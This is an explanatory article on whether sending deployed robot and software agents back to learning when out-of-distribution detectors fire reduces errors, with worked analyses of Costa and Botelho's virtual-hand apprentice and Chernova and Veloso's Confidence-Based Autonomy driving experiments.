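# Sending a deployed agent back to learning when it meets unfamiliar conditions: does it reduce incorrect actions?

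## What it means to send an agent back to learning

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions, such as a warehouse robot, a driverless car or a program that operates a web browser. Developers usually train an agent and then release it with its behaviour fixed. Eventually the agent meets conditions unlike any in its training, and it may act wrongly. Some agents have a rule that stops their work in unfamiliar conditions, sends them back to learning, and lets them resume work once they pass a test.

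*Learning by Observation of Agent Software Images* (Costa and Botelho, 2014) calls the two modes the execution state and the learning state. In the execution state, an agent acts on what it has already learned. In the learning state, it puts its task aside and gathers new knowledge, either from a teacher (whoever shows it what to do) or by trial and error. A switch is a change from one state to the other.

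Switching back to learning is meant to reduce incorrect actions, which may be collisions, failed tasks or departures from what an expert would do, depending on the experiment. Whether it does is hard to check, because an agent that stops acting also stops making mistakes, whether or not it learns anything.

### Why a policy always produces an action

The rule that maps what an agent perceives to the action it takes is its policy. Nowadays the policy is usually a neural network, and a network returns an output for any input of the right size. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out the usual design for an agent with a fixed menu of actions. The network computes one number per action, a preference, and the softmax function turns the preferences $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into probabilities:

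$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{x_j}}$$

The action probabilities are always positive and add up to one, whatever the input. For example, a hypothetical robot in a corridor can turn left, go straight or turn right. In a familiar corridor, its preferences for these actions might be 0, 4 and 0, which gives "straight" a probability of 96%. If the corridor fills with smoke, the preferences might be 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which gives probabilities of 37%, 33% and 30%. A robot that takes the most likely action would then turn left, because it has no option for "none of these". Continuous actions have the same problem. For a steering angle, the network typically outputs the mean of a bell curve, so it always produces an angle.

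Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets and found that outputs tend to drift toward a constant as inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. They attribute the drift to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the later layers, so that the network's fixed terms dominate the output. If the same holds for driving, a policy that learned mostly on straight roads would tend to go straight in unfamiliar conditions.

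Kang and colleagues also used the drift to make classifiers abstain. They trained classifiers to predict a reward of +1 for the right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, which is less than the reward for abstaining, so the network drifts toward abstaining. But the drift is only a tendency, and it fails for some inputs, such as those altered to fool the network.

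*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) cites earlier warnings that softmax probabilities can stay high far from the training data. Both findings can be true, because confidence may fall on average while some inputs still get a confident wrong answer. An agent has to act on individual inputs, which is a good reason to add a separate check for unfamiliar conditions.

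### What a detector measures

That component is the detector, which computes a score at each step. A higher score means stronger evidence that conditions are out-of-distribution (OOD), or different from those in training. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight ways to compute the score. One measures how far the current readings lie from the training average, allowing for their usual spread. Another trains a second network to predict what will happen next from the current state and action, and uses its prediction error as the score. A designer can also train several predictors on different samples of the data and measure how much they disagree, since their predictions often diverge where there was little training data.

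The choice matters because conditions can be unfamiliar in two ways. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) distinguish states that the agent seldom reached in training from environments that respond differently to the same actions. A robot that enters a room it has never visited is in a new state. If someone waxes the floor of its usual room, the robot may detect nothing unusual until its wheels slip. A score based on distance from the training average can miss the waxed floor entirely, whereas prediction error may rise in both cases. Real detectors do well on some kinds of change and poorly on others.

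A network may also handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on an ordinary one. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that engineers should judge a monitor by the wrong outputs it catches, not by the novelty it flags. For this reason, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who study software that finds the runway in landing images, separate three checks in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*: whether the aircraft is in the conditions engineers designed the system for, whether the image resembles the training images, and whether the network's internal signals or output look like those of a failure. A detector of unfamiliarity makes only the second check, so it is a stand-in for a detector of coming errors.

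### The loop, step by step

While the agent works, the detector scores how unfamiliar the conditions are. The agent follows its normal policy unless the score exceeds a threshold, in which case it stops following that policy and learns. It is then tested. If it passes, it resumes its task; otherwise it keeps learning or gives up.

Each step involves a decision that may not be obvious, such as where to set the threshold. Developers usually set it from familiar data because that is the data they have. Most detectors in OOD-RL-Bench, for example, use a high percentile of the scores from ordinary runs. Even with the threshold at the 99th percentile, an agent that decides 20 times a second would cross it about once every five seconds during normal operation.

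An agent that stops following its normal policy needs a fallback, and learning is one of several options. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) also list calling a human operator and following a safe routine with reduced performance. They add that if developers retrain the policy, they may also have to retrain the detector, which could otherwise keep flagging conditions as unfamiliar after the agent has learned to handle them.

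*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) describes a robot system that runs the whole loop without a teacher. A learned model predicts the robot's sensor readings and rewards 15 steps ahead, and the system tracks the average gap between prediction and measurement. When the gap for either readings or rewards strays more than three standard deviations from its running mean, the system starts retraining both the model and the policy. It stops when several measures, including the reward and the training losses, have settled and remained stable. One simulated four-legged robot with a weakened leg never reached that point, and the attempt failed.

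In this design the robot keeps moving while it learns, and it learns from the results, including stumbles and crashes. Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that trial-and-error methods need to make a mistake several times before they can learn not to repeat it. A fair count of errors has to include those made while the robot is learning.

Many systems that learn after release have no way to detect unfamiliar conditions. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of humanoid robots that improve themselves in use, discusses varied training beforehand and adaptation afterwards as two common remedies for changed conditions. Neither remedy includes a rule for when adaptation should begin, but a detector can trigger it.

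*Position* (2026), an essay on agents that learn from reward, argues that an agent in a world too complex for it to represent fully should never stop learning, though it allows exceptions such as a checkers program that already plays perfectly. On this view, the agent should not have separate learning and deployed states. The best reply is probably the practical one that separating them lets people test a fixed policy and choose a safer place or a better time for the mistakes that learning involves.

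### Why resuming is harder than stopping

If a single threshold decided both when an agent stops to learn and when it resumes acting, an agent whose score hovered around that threshold would keep switching between the two. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, worked out how much time this takes when the teacher is a person who must walk over and take the controls. Each intervention needs one handover at the start and another at the end. If an action takes one unit of time and a handover takes L units, a teacher who steps in ten times for two actions each needs 20L + 20 units, while one who steps in twice for ten actions each needs 4L + 20. When a handover takes as long as ten actions, the totals are 220 and 60 units for the same twenty corrections.

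LazyDAgger therefore has two thresholds. The robot calls the teacher when the gap between its own action and the teacher's looks likely to exceed the higher threshold, and it resumes control only when the gap has fallen below the lower one. The range between them, called a hysteresis band, prevents frequent switching between robot and teacher, just as it keeps a household thermostat from repeatedly turning the boiler on and off.

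The robot can also have better evidence for deciding when to resume acting alone than for deciding when to stop. While it acts alone, it has to predict how far its action is from what the teacher would do, and the prediction may be wrong. Once the teacher has taken over, the robot can propose an action at every step and compare it with the teacher's action. SafeDAgger, the method Hoque and colleagues built on, used the prediction for both decisions and could hand control back too early.

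How strict the test should be depends on the job. Domberg and Schildbach note that an inspection robot with a damaged joint may only need to relearn enough to reach a safe spot and wait for a mechanic, whereas nobody can come and fix a planetary rover.

No choice of thresholds removes every mistake. A false alarm occurs when the agent switches back to learning although it would have acted correctly. A missed detection occurs when the agent errs in an unfamiliar condition without switching. Raising the threshold for stopping reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, explain that missed detections lower safety, while false alarms lower availability, the system's ability to do its job. Before release, developers can estimate how often a detector will fire in ordinary conditions by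 recording as many ordinary runs as they like, but how much it will miss depends on conditions that nobody has met yet.

### Three ways to make fewer errors

If an agent with a switch makes fewer errors than one without, it may have acted less often. A teacher may also have acted in its place. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), for example, describes robots that alternate between an "autonomous mode" and a "supervisor mode", and an error count for the whole run would mix the robot's actions with the human's. Or the agent may have learned to act better in conditions where it used to fail. The agent itself has improved only in this last case.

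An invented example shows how similar the three can look. An agent takes 1,000 steps, 100 of them in unfamiliar conditions. It errs on 50% of the unfamiliar steps and 2% of the familiar ones, which makes 50 + 18 = 68 errors. With a detector that fires on 80% of the unfamiliar steps and, wrongly, on 5% of the familiar ones, the agent skips 80 + 45 = 125 steps and takes 875. It makes about 10 errors on the 20 remaining unfamiliar steps and 17 on the 855 familiar ones, or 27 in all. If the agent instead has no detector but learns beforehand until its error rate in the unfamiliar conditions is 10%, it makes 10 + 18 = 28 errors.

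| Arrangement | Steps the agent takes | Steps a teacher takes | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switch | 1,000 | 0 | 68 |
| Stop on detection | 875 | 0 | 27 |
| A faultless teacher takes over on detection | 875 | 125 | 27 |
| Agent has learned | 1,000 | 0 | 28 |

The last three rows look equal on errors alone, but the agent that only stops leaves an eighth of its work undone. If it had taken the 125 skipped steps, it would have got about 41 wrong and 84 right, so it gives up about two correct actions for every error it avoids. Those 84 are all false alarms in the sense defined above. Nearly half of them fall on unfamiliar steps, where the detector correctly flagged the novelty but the agent would have acted correctly anyway. Even a perfect novelty detector could not eliminate all errors, because 18 of the original 68 occur in familiar conditions.

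Guerin and colleagues define a separate measure for each of these quantities. If each error counts as one unit of hazard and each correct action as one unit of useful work, stopping has a Safety Gain of 0.041 per step (hazard removed), a Residual Hazard of 0.027 (hazard left over) and an Availability Cost of 0.084 (work lost).

The row for the agent that has learned overstates the benefit of learning because it leaves out the errors made while learning. Learning saves 40 errors per 1,000 steps here. If the agent made 200 errors while learning by trial and error, it would need 5,000 further steps in the same unfamiliar conditions to break even.

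### What a fair test would compare

To tell these effects apart, an experimenter would run the same agent through the same conditions under four arrangements:

- no switch at all;
- a detector that makes the agent stop and wait, with no learning;
- the same amount of learning as a detector would have triggered, but at random times;
- learning whenever the detector fires.

Comparing no switch with stopping shows the effect of inaction alone. Comparing learning at random times with learning on detection shows whether the detector helps, since any agent may improve with extra lessons, whatever prompted them. The experimenter should then test each policy on new unfamiliar conditions, without the detector or the teacher, to see whether the agent itself improved.

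In the invented example, the detector would probably help. If the agent learned on the 125 steps where the detector fires, 80 of them would fall in unfamiliar conditions, compared with only 12 or 13 if it learned on 125 steps chosen at random. That advantage depends on unfamiliar conditions being rare and scattered. When a robot damages a joint, every later step is unfamiliar, so learning at random times after the damage would work about as well as learning on detection.

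Hoque and colleagues ran something close to the random-times control on simulated walking robots. They gave a policy that only copies recorded demonstrations as much extra data as LazyDAgger had gathered, on average, when the robot called for help. LazyDAgger still performed better, which supports starting lessons when the robot is in difficulty. But LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the teacher's actions so that the robot sees a wider range of situations. The copying policy was trained without this noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the detector's effect.

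## The virtual hand experiment: an agent that returns to observing experts

Costa and Botelho's learning and execution states are part of a software agent that learns by watching other software agents. They published the full design in 2013. It includes a rule specifically for unfamiliar conditions, and its main test is small enough to follow step by step.

### What the agent observes

Programs cannot see one another, so each agent in this design publishes a readable description of itself, called its software image. The image lists the agent's sensors and possible actions and records recent snapshots, each of which pairs an action with the conditions in which the agent chose it. The learner, or apprentice, looks up experts in a shared index, picks one with matching sensors and actions, and copies that expert's snapshots into memory.

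The expert continues its own task throughout, and nobody does the apprentice's work while it learns, so a low error count can't come from a teacher acting in its place.

In the main test, the apprentice agent controls a virtual hand that should show the numbers one to five in sign language. A generator supplies the numbers and stops at the end of its sequence until the agent resets it. The agent has six actions. Five of them each raise or lower one finger, and the sixth resets the generator. The right action depends on the current position of the hand as well as the number. To go from two to one, for example, the agent only has to lower the middle finger. Five numbers, 32 finger positions and two generator states give at most 320 conditions.

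### Two ways of proposing an action

In the first method, recall, the agent stores snapshots in a tree that links each one to those that followed it. To choose an action, the agent finds the stored snapshot that best matches its own last action and the conditions at that moment, then looks at what experts did next. Costa and Botelho calculate each candidate action's reliability, from 0 to 1, as the share of its stored conditions that match the current ones. If the number and the generator state match but the hand position does not, the reliability is 2/3.

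Classification, the other method, ignores the order of events. It uses the KStar algorithm to find the stored conditions closest to the current ones, and proposes the action that goes with them. Closer matches get higher reliability scores, up to 1 for identical conditions.

Each method also has a weight, which rises when its best proposal is right and falls when that proposal is wrong. The agent multiplies each proposal's reliability by its method's weight and takes the action with the highest product. For example, if recall has a weight of 0.3 and proposes an action with reliability 0.9, the product is 0.27. If classification has a weight of 0.7 and proposes another action with reliability 0.6, the product is 0.42, so the agent takes that action.

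### How confidence rises and falls

A running total called confidence determines which state the agent is in. In the learning state, the agent proposes an action for each snapshot it observes, without executing it, and compares the proposal with what the expert did. If they match, the agent adds the proposal's reliability to its confidence. If they differ, it subtracts the reliability, so a mistake lowers confidence more when the match with memory looked good.

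In the execution state, the agent has no expert's action to compare with its own. A simple monitor lowers confidence if something goes wrong while the agent carries out the action. Costa and Botelho acknowledge that an action can run without any problem and still be the wrong choice. Their design lets a teacher judge the choice, but they left teachers out of their experiments.

The agent starts to act when its confidence rises above an upper threshold and returns to learning when its confidence falls below a lower one. The gap between the thresholds works like LazyDAgger's hysteresis band. An earlier version, in Costa and Botelho's *Learning by Observation in Software Agents* (2012), used a single threshold for both decisions.

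### The forced switch

A separate rule can send the agent back to learning however high its confidence is. It treats conditions as unfamiliar if the agent has never observed an expert in exactly those conditions. There is no score for how unfamiliar they are, only a counter, which works as follows:

1. If the agent acts in unfamiliar conditions and its evaluation judges the action inappropriate, the counter goes up by one.
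2. If the evaluation finds no fault with an action in unfamiliar conditions, the counter stays where it is.
3. If the agent meets familiar conditions, the counter goes back to zero.
4. If the counter reaches its limit, confidence drops to a set value below the lower threshold, and the agent returns to learning.

The limit is adjustable. In *Learning Control Knowledge by Observation in Software Agents*, a doctoral thesis on the same agent, Costa (2013) set it at three for the virtual hand.

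Under Costa and Botelho's rule, the counter tracks errors within an unbroken run of unfamiliar conditions, although they describe it as the number of consecutive unfamiliar conditions. With a limit of three, an agent that acts wrongly, rightly, wrongly and wrongly again in unfamiliar conditions switches back to learning after the fourth action. If it instead errs twice, meets one familiar condition and then errs twice more in unfamiliar ones, it does not switch despite its four errors, because the familiar condition resets the counter.

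At this setting, the trigger therefore forces a switch only after the agent has taken at least three inappropriate actions. A detector that scores conditions before the agent acts could in principle prevent the first one. The delay matters little when the error is a misplaced finger, but it would matter a great deal in a car. But the rule should produce few false alarms, because the counter does not change when the agent handles unfamiliar conditions correctly.

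Catching wrong actions then depends entirely on the evaluation, which without a teacher is only the simple monitor. Costa and Botelho say the forced switch caused most of the later returns to learning, so the monitor must have caught some wrong actions. They don't explain how moving the wrong finger would show up as a problem in execution.

Another weakness is that the agent can resume work without having seen an expert act in the conditions where it failed. After the switch, it watches whatever the experts happen to be doing and resumes work once it predicts their actions well enough. If it instead looked for an expert in the conditions that caused the trouble, it would need another rule for giving up the search, because such an expert might never turn up.

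Watching experts cannot teach an apprentice how to get out of a position that experts never reach. Costa gives the example of a hand with only the little finger raised, which represents no number but which an apprentice can reach by mistake.

### Choosing the thresholds

Costa and Botelho ran a 4,000-step simulation for each of many pairs of thresholds and counted the correct actions. The agent starts work before it has learned enough if the upper threshold is too low, and keeps learning when it could be acting if the threshold is too high. When the two thresholds are very close, the slightest error sends the agent back to learning. When they are far apart, the agent is slow to return to learning after mistakes and slow to resume work afterwards.

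The best values were 10 for the lower threshold and 15 for the upper. With these, the agent performed 3,923 correct actions. An agent that starts with no confidence needs at least 16 correct predictions to exceed 15, because each adds at most 1.

This way of choosing thresholds treats a step spent learning and a wrong action as equally bad, because neither adds a correct action. Where errors do more harm than lost time, the best upper threshold would probably be higher. The exact optimum also deserves little weight because the figure of 3,923 was not typical. In 100 later runs with the same thresholds and the same kind of conditions, the agent averaged only 3,709 actions, correct and incorrect combined.

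### Results over 4,000 steps

Costa and Botelho compared two settings, each with 100 runs of 4,000 steps. In the first, the apprentice's generator produced the same sequence of numbers as the experts' generators, and the apprentice executed 3,905 actions, all of them appropriate. In the second, every generator had its own sequence, and the apprentice averaged about 3,709 actions, of which 92.95% were appropriate. After the initial learning period, returns to learning took up at most 3% of the steps.

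Individual runs varied widely around the average. The standard deviation was 7.73 percentage points, and since no run can exceed 100%, at least one must have fallen below 85%. Costa and Botelho attribute the variation to chance differences in which experts the apprentice observed.

A repeat of the second setting in the thesis, with other parameter values, gave a similar 93.41%. But the number of actions averaged 3,589, with a standard deviation of 853, which is only possible if at least one run spent more than half its steps learning. An agent with this rule can evidently lose a lot of working time.

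Costa also tried a harder version in which the snapshots left out the position of the hand. An apprentice whose sequence of numbers differed from the experts' got only 11.9% of its actions right, and it never returned to learning after the initial period. Without the hand position, few distinct conditions remain, so nearly everything looks familiar even though the right action is unclear. The apprentice had passed the test for starting work because recall could predict the experts' sequences.

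Adding a teacher to this version raised the share of appropriate actions to 81.8%. The table divides the 4,000 steps of each setting into right actions, wrong actions and learning, using approximate counts calculated from the reported averages.

| Setting | Reported by | Right actions | Wrong actions | Steps spent learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sequence as experts | Costa and Botelho | 3,905 | 0 | 95 |
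| Different sequences | Costa and Botelho | 3,448 | 261 | 291 |
| Different sequences, hand position hidden | Costa | 440 | 3,256 | 304 |
| Different sequences, hand position hidden, with teacher | Costa | 2,876 | 640 | 484 |

With the teacher, the agent made about 2,600 fewer errors but took only about 180 fewer actions, so inaction explains very little of the improvement. The teacher's negative feedback lowered the agent's confidence, which sent it back to observing experts more often. The agent also stored each action the teacher rejected and tried its next-best proposal when the same conditions recurred. Costa did not test these two effects separately, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from returning to the learning state.

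Costa and Botelho also give learning times in seconds, but the time for the setting with different sequences does not fit their other figures. They report 134.98 seconds, but 291 learning steps at their stated 35.8 milliseconds each come to about 10.4 seconds. The figures for the first setting agree (95 steps at 17.05 milliseconds each come to 1.62 seconds). The step counts are the safer measure of how much learning each setting required.

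### Did the forced switch reduce errors?

Comparing the two main settings doesn't show whether the forced switch reduces incorrect actions, because the switch was active in both. The settings differed in the conditions the apprentice faced, so the drop from 100% to 92.95% shows that unfamiliar sequences are harder. Costa and Botelho report no run with the same sequences and experts but the switch disabled, which they would have needed to isolate its effect. Of the four arrangements in a fair comparison, they tested only learning on detection.

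The reported figures limit how much inaction could have raised the agent's share of appropriate actions. Later learning periods took at most 120 of the 4,000 steps. If the agent had acted on all 120 and been wrong every time, its share would have been about 90% instead of 92.95%, so pausing at difficult moments can have added at most about three percentage points. How much the agent gained from what it learned in those periods remains unknown.

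A comparison without the counter would have been easy, since setting a very high limit effectively disables it. Costa varied the limit and recommends keeping it below ten. This suggests that switching promptly helped, but the thesis gives no error counts for the other limits.

Costa nevertheless concludes that the apprentice makes fewer incorrect actions after additional learning periods. The best support comes from a different task, in which the apprentice learns to work out arithmetic expressions by watching an expert. When its expressions differed from the expert's, it learned for about 86 steps at the start and then returned to learning for several short periods, about 146 learning steps in total. Of its 2,710 answers, 98.9% were correct, and Costa reports that all the wrong ones came early in the run. That timing fits the claim, but an agent that never went back to learning might have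 done as well on this task.

Two other learning programs in the same test had as many learning steps as the apprentice, all at the start, and got 4% and 12% of their answers right. The whole gap may be due to what they could observe, rather than to the apprentice's return to learning. These programs saw only the visible effects of the expert's actions, and most of the calculation had none. Even when given the same expressions as the expert, they got 49% right, while the apprentice got 100%.

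In Costa and Botelho's remaining experiment, an apprentice agent learns to drive an underpowered car up a hill. The apprentice faces the same conditions as the experts, so the experiment does not test the switch back to learning. A driving simulator experiment by the roboticists Chernova and Veloso provides better evidence of a measured reduction in errors.

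## The driving simulator experiment: stopping to request a demonstration

Costa and Botelho's apprentice has to act wrongly several times before the forced switch sends it back to learning. In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, first published in 2009, Chernova and Veloso (2014) describe an agent that learns to drive on a simulated highway. Before each action, it either goes ahead or stops and requests a demonstration from a human teacher. Chernova and Veloso also trained an agent that made no requests, a comparison that Costa and Botelho's experiment lacked.

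### When the agent stops

Chernova and Veloso call their method Confidence-Based Autonomy. The agent starts with no knowledge of the task. Each demonstration pairs a state, meaning the agent's readings at one moment, with the action the teacher chose. From these pairs the agent trains a classifier, which serves as its policy. Given a new state, the classifier returns an action and a confidence score for that single decision. (In Costa and Botelho's design, confidence is a running total over many predictions.)

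The agent carries out the classifier's action only if two conditions hold:

$$c > \tau_{\text{conf}} \quad \text{and} \quad d < \tau_{\text{dist}}$$

Here $c$ is the confidence score and $d$ is the straight-line distance from the present state to the most similar demonstrated state. The distance threshold $\tau_{\text{dist}}$ is three times the average distance between a demonstrated state and its nearest neighbour. If that average is 2 units, for example, the agent stops in any state 6 or more units from every demonstrated state.

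If either condition fails, the agent pauses and requests a demonstration. After the teacher picks an action, the agent adds the new pair to its data, retrains the classifier, recalculates the thresholds and carries out the action. The agent can therefore return to the learning state for only one action. On the highway, however, the agent retrained after every ten new demonstrations.

While it waits, the agent keeps reading its sensors. If the traffic changes and the new state passes both checks, it resumes on its own without having learned anything. This is reasonable, because the agent is no longer in the state that made it stop.

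### Unfamiliar and ambiguous states

The two conditions deal with different problems. A state is unfamiliar if it lies far from every demonstration. It is ambiguous if similar demonstrations disagree about the right action, perhaps because the teacher was inconsistent, the sensors were noisy or the teacher could see something the agent's sensors could not detect. A check for unfamiliarity alone would miss an ambiguous state, because the agent has seen many similar states.

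A confidence check alone would not cover both problems, as Chernova and Veloso explain with an example in which the demonstrations form a ring. Many classifiers are most confident in the middle of their data, but the middle of a ring is empty. An agent that checked only its confidence would go ahead there, although it had never seen a demonstration nearby, while the distance check would stop it.

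Distance has its own weakness because it depends on the units of the readings. On the simulated highway, moving to the next lane changes the lane number by 1, while the distance to another car ranges from −25 to 25. Unless the designer rescales these readings, a lane change counts as a very small difference under the rule.

To set the confidence threshold, the agent holds back some demonstrations, trains on the rest and checks which of the held-back ones the classifier gets wrong. The threshold is the average confidence of those mistakes:

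$$\tau_{\text{conf},i} = \frac{1}{|M_i|} \sum_{M_i} c$$

Each part of the classifier has its own threshold, so $M_i$ is the set of mistakes in one part. If a part makes no mistakes, its threshold is zero and only the distance check can stop the agent there. Earlier methods used a single threshold chosen by hand, which tends to be too strict in some places and too lax in others. In one of Chernova and Veloso's illustrations, a single threshold would cause false alarms at 28% of the points, marking them as uncertain although the classifier gets them all right.

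A demonstration can't always resolve the uncertainty that led the robot to request it. If a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, a teacher will sometimes choose left and sometimes right, and more demonstrations add to the disagreement. Chernova (2009), in *Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration*, measured this effect using recorded demonstrations of a humanoid robot walking around a post. The robot ended up with a policy that was confident everywhere in only 20% of trials. In the rest, some states would have triggered requests indefinitely. Chernova then let the robot treat a cluster of conflicting demonstrations as a free choice between the actions, which raised the share to 90% and reduced the average number of demonstrations from 100 to 67.

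### The simulated highway

The agent's car travels at a fixed 60 miles an hour among cars going 20 to 40. It can't brake, so it has to steer around them. The road has three traffic lanes and a shoulder on each side, and the agent has three actions: stay in lane, move one lane left or move one lane right. Its state consists of its lane number and the distance to the nearest car in each traffic lane, with added noise. The teacher demonstrates with a keyboard, and the simulator pauses during each request.

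Every training method began with the same 300 demonstrations, which the teacher gave in about a minute of continuous driving. After every 100 further demonstrations, Chernova and Veloso tested the agent for 1,000 steps on a stretch of road it had not trained on. They measured the share of steps in which the car was touching another car. The teacher scored 0% on this stretch, and a car that drove straight down the middle lane would score 30%.

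They also recorded how much time the agent spent in each lane, because collisions alone could make an agent look like a better driver than it was. At one point in training, an agent had few collisions because it drove mostly along the empty left shoulder. A hundred demonstrations later, it had moved to the centre lane, as the teacher preferred, but had not learned to avoid the cars there, and its collision rate was 38.8%.

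### Five ways to choose demonstrations

The five methods differ in who chooses the demonstrations and when. In teacher-guided training, the teacher watched the agent drive and then demonstrated whatever she thought would help. She had no information about its confidence and could not go back to correct a particular mistake. In two other methods, the agent requested every demonstration, using either a single confidence threshold or several.

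With correction only, the agent never requested demonstrations. The teacher watched it drive and, when it made a mistake, indicated what it should have done. The agent paired the corrected action with the state in which it had made the mistake, then retrained. Chernova explains that the wrong action still runs to completion because interrupting a robot partway through a movement could leave it unstable. A correction can therefore help the agent avoid repeating a mistake, but can't undo it. The full method combines corrections with requests based on several thresholds.

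| Method | Who chose the demonstrations | Demonstrations used | Final collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-guided | Teacher, in advance | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Requests, single threshold | Agent | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Requests, several thresholds | Agent | 504 | 1.9% |
| Correction only | Teacher, after mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Full method | Agent and teacher | 703 | 0% |

All five agents ended up with lane preferences similar to the teacher's, so none of them achieved its low collision rate by staying on the shoulder.

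The totals include the 300 opening demonstrations. The agent with several thresholds needed 204 more, compared with 1,000 more for the teacher-guided agent. This is good evidence that the checks trigger requests at useful moments, but part of the gap comes from the rules for ending training. The agents that requested demonstrations trained until the requests stopped, while the teacher-guided agent trained until the teacher saw no further improvement. The single-threshold agent was already driving much like the teacher after 700 demonstrations but kept making requests until it had 1,008.

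The collision rates of the first three methods are too close to rank confidently. A 1,000-step test lasts 200 seconds at five steps a second, so rates of 1.9% and 2.7% mean about 4 and 5 seconds of contact. Chernova and Veloso report one result per method and no measure of how much it would vary if they retrained the agent.

### 188 collisions instead of 278

The agent trained by correction alone reached 0% with fewer demonstrations than the full method, but it had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 for the agent that could also request demonstrations. The table covers only the finished drivers, so it leaves out these collisions and makes correction alone look like the best method.

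With requests, there were 90 fewer collisions, a reduction of 90 / 278, or about 32%. The full method used 156 more demonstrations, which is 156 / 90, or about 1.7, for each collision avoided. That may not be worthwhile in a simulator, where a crash does no harm. For a robot that could injure someone or break itself, a couple of extra keystrokes would be very little effort to avoid a collision.

This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the requests. As Chernova and Veloso point out, the correction-only method is the full method with thresholds so lax that the agent always counts as confident. They suggest that a user could adjust the thresholds to strike a balance between the two, but they tested no intermediate settings.

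Chernova and Veloso attribute 83% of the 703 demonstrations to the agent's side of the method, which leaves about 120 corrections. The 83% must include the 300 opening demonstrations. Otherwise there would be only about 69 corrections in all, and the last 100 demonstrations alone contained 73. That means the agent made about 283 requests. The agent without requests needed 247 corrections, about twice as many as 120, so the 283 requests in effect replaced about 127 corrections.

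Chernova and Veloso interpret the roughly 150 extra demonstrations, about 55% of the requests, as cases where the agent would have acted correctly without help. They infer this from the difference in totals and did not check individual requests. Even if they are right, some of these unnecessary requests may have raised the agent's confidence enough to prevent later ones.

The requests probably reduced collisions during training both by letting the teacher choose the action at risky moments and by giving the agent extra lessons that helped it learn sooner. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. The agent did not avoid collisions by standing still, because the simulator paused whenever it stopped. Both agents finished with a collision rate of 0%, so the requests made training safer but didn't produce a measurably better driver.

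Chernova and Veloso report that training with the full method took about an hour and a half, but they give no time for training with corrections only. If the corrections-only agent spent more time driving, it had more chances to crash, and the difference in collisions per mile would be smaller than 32%.

### Confident mistakes

The agent with several thresholds stopped making requests after 504 demonstrations and still had a collision rate of 1.9%. Typically it merged too close to another car and touched its bumper. It made these mistakes with high confidence in states that resembled its demonstrations, so neither check triggered a request. Because this method gives the agent new demonstrations only when it requests them, it would have gone on making the same mistakes.

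Chernova and Veloso blame the classifier for generalising too broadly. The way they set the threshold also lets some mistakes through. Suppose the classifier gets three held-back demonstrations wrong, with confidence scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The threshold is their average, 0.6, so if the agent made a similar mistake with a confidence of 0.7, it would act without requesting a demonstration. Chernova and Veloso chose the average so that a few noisy points would not distort the threshold, and they mention the maximum as a more cautious option. The maximum would catch more such mistakes but also produce more requests.

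In the full method, the teacher corrected the mistakes the agent made when it was confident. Most requests came in the first few minutes, when nearly everything was new to the agent. By the end, it rarely requested a demonstration, and 73 of the last 100 demonstrations were corrections. So someone still has to watch the agent after its requests have almost stopped, even though it appears to need the least supervision then.

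### Other teachers, and a world that doesn't pause

All these results come from one teacher, one of the paper's two authors, who knew how each method worked and decided when the agent needed correcting. The simulator also gave her more time than a real road would. It paused during requests, and during the correction-only training it ran at two frames a second instead of five so that she could correct the agent accurately.

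Suay (2016) tried Confidence-Based Autonomy with 31 other people, only six of whom considered themselves expert roboticists. Each had ten minutes to teach a small humanoid robot to clear crawling toy bugs off a table. The robot could sweep a bug toward a pickup spot, pick it up with a magnet or wait. The bugs kept moving when the robot requested help.

The participants also tried two other teaching methods, rewarding the robot's actions and moving its arms by hand. On average, they taught sweeping and picking up most accurately with Confidence-Based Autonomy. Moving the arms by hand worked best for waiting, but with that method the robot waited by default unless taught to do something else.

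Because the bugs kept moving, some participants corrected the robot too late, and it attached their answer to a later state than the one they had in mind, which corrupted its training data. Others spread their demonstrations so widely that the classifier couldn't clearly distinguish where each action belonged, and three people gave too few for it to make confident predictions. Suay did not run the method with the requests turned off, so the study doesn't show whether the one-third reduction in collisions would hold for ordinary teachers.

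### Distance or confidence?

Chernova and Veloso always used the distance and confidence checks together when testing requests, and they don't report how many requests each one triggered. The reduction from 278 collisions to 188 might be due mostly to requests in unfamiliar states, mostly to requests in ambiguous ones, or to both. This is a serious gap for the question of whether an agent should stop in unfamiliar conditions, because the confidence check can also stop an agent in conditions it knows well.

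*On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics* (Laskey, 2018) later compared similar checks separately. Laskey trained a simulated car on demonstrations and then let it drive, repeating this on 50 tracks, and measured how many of the risky states each detector judged safe. One detector was a confidence check whose threshold was set from the average of past mistakes, much as in Confidence-Based Autonomy. It missed more risky states than a detector that draws a boundary around the training data. Combining that boundary with a second one around states where the policy had already made mistakes worked best.

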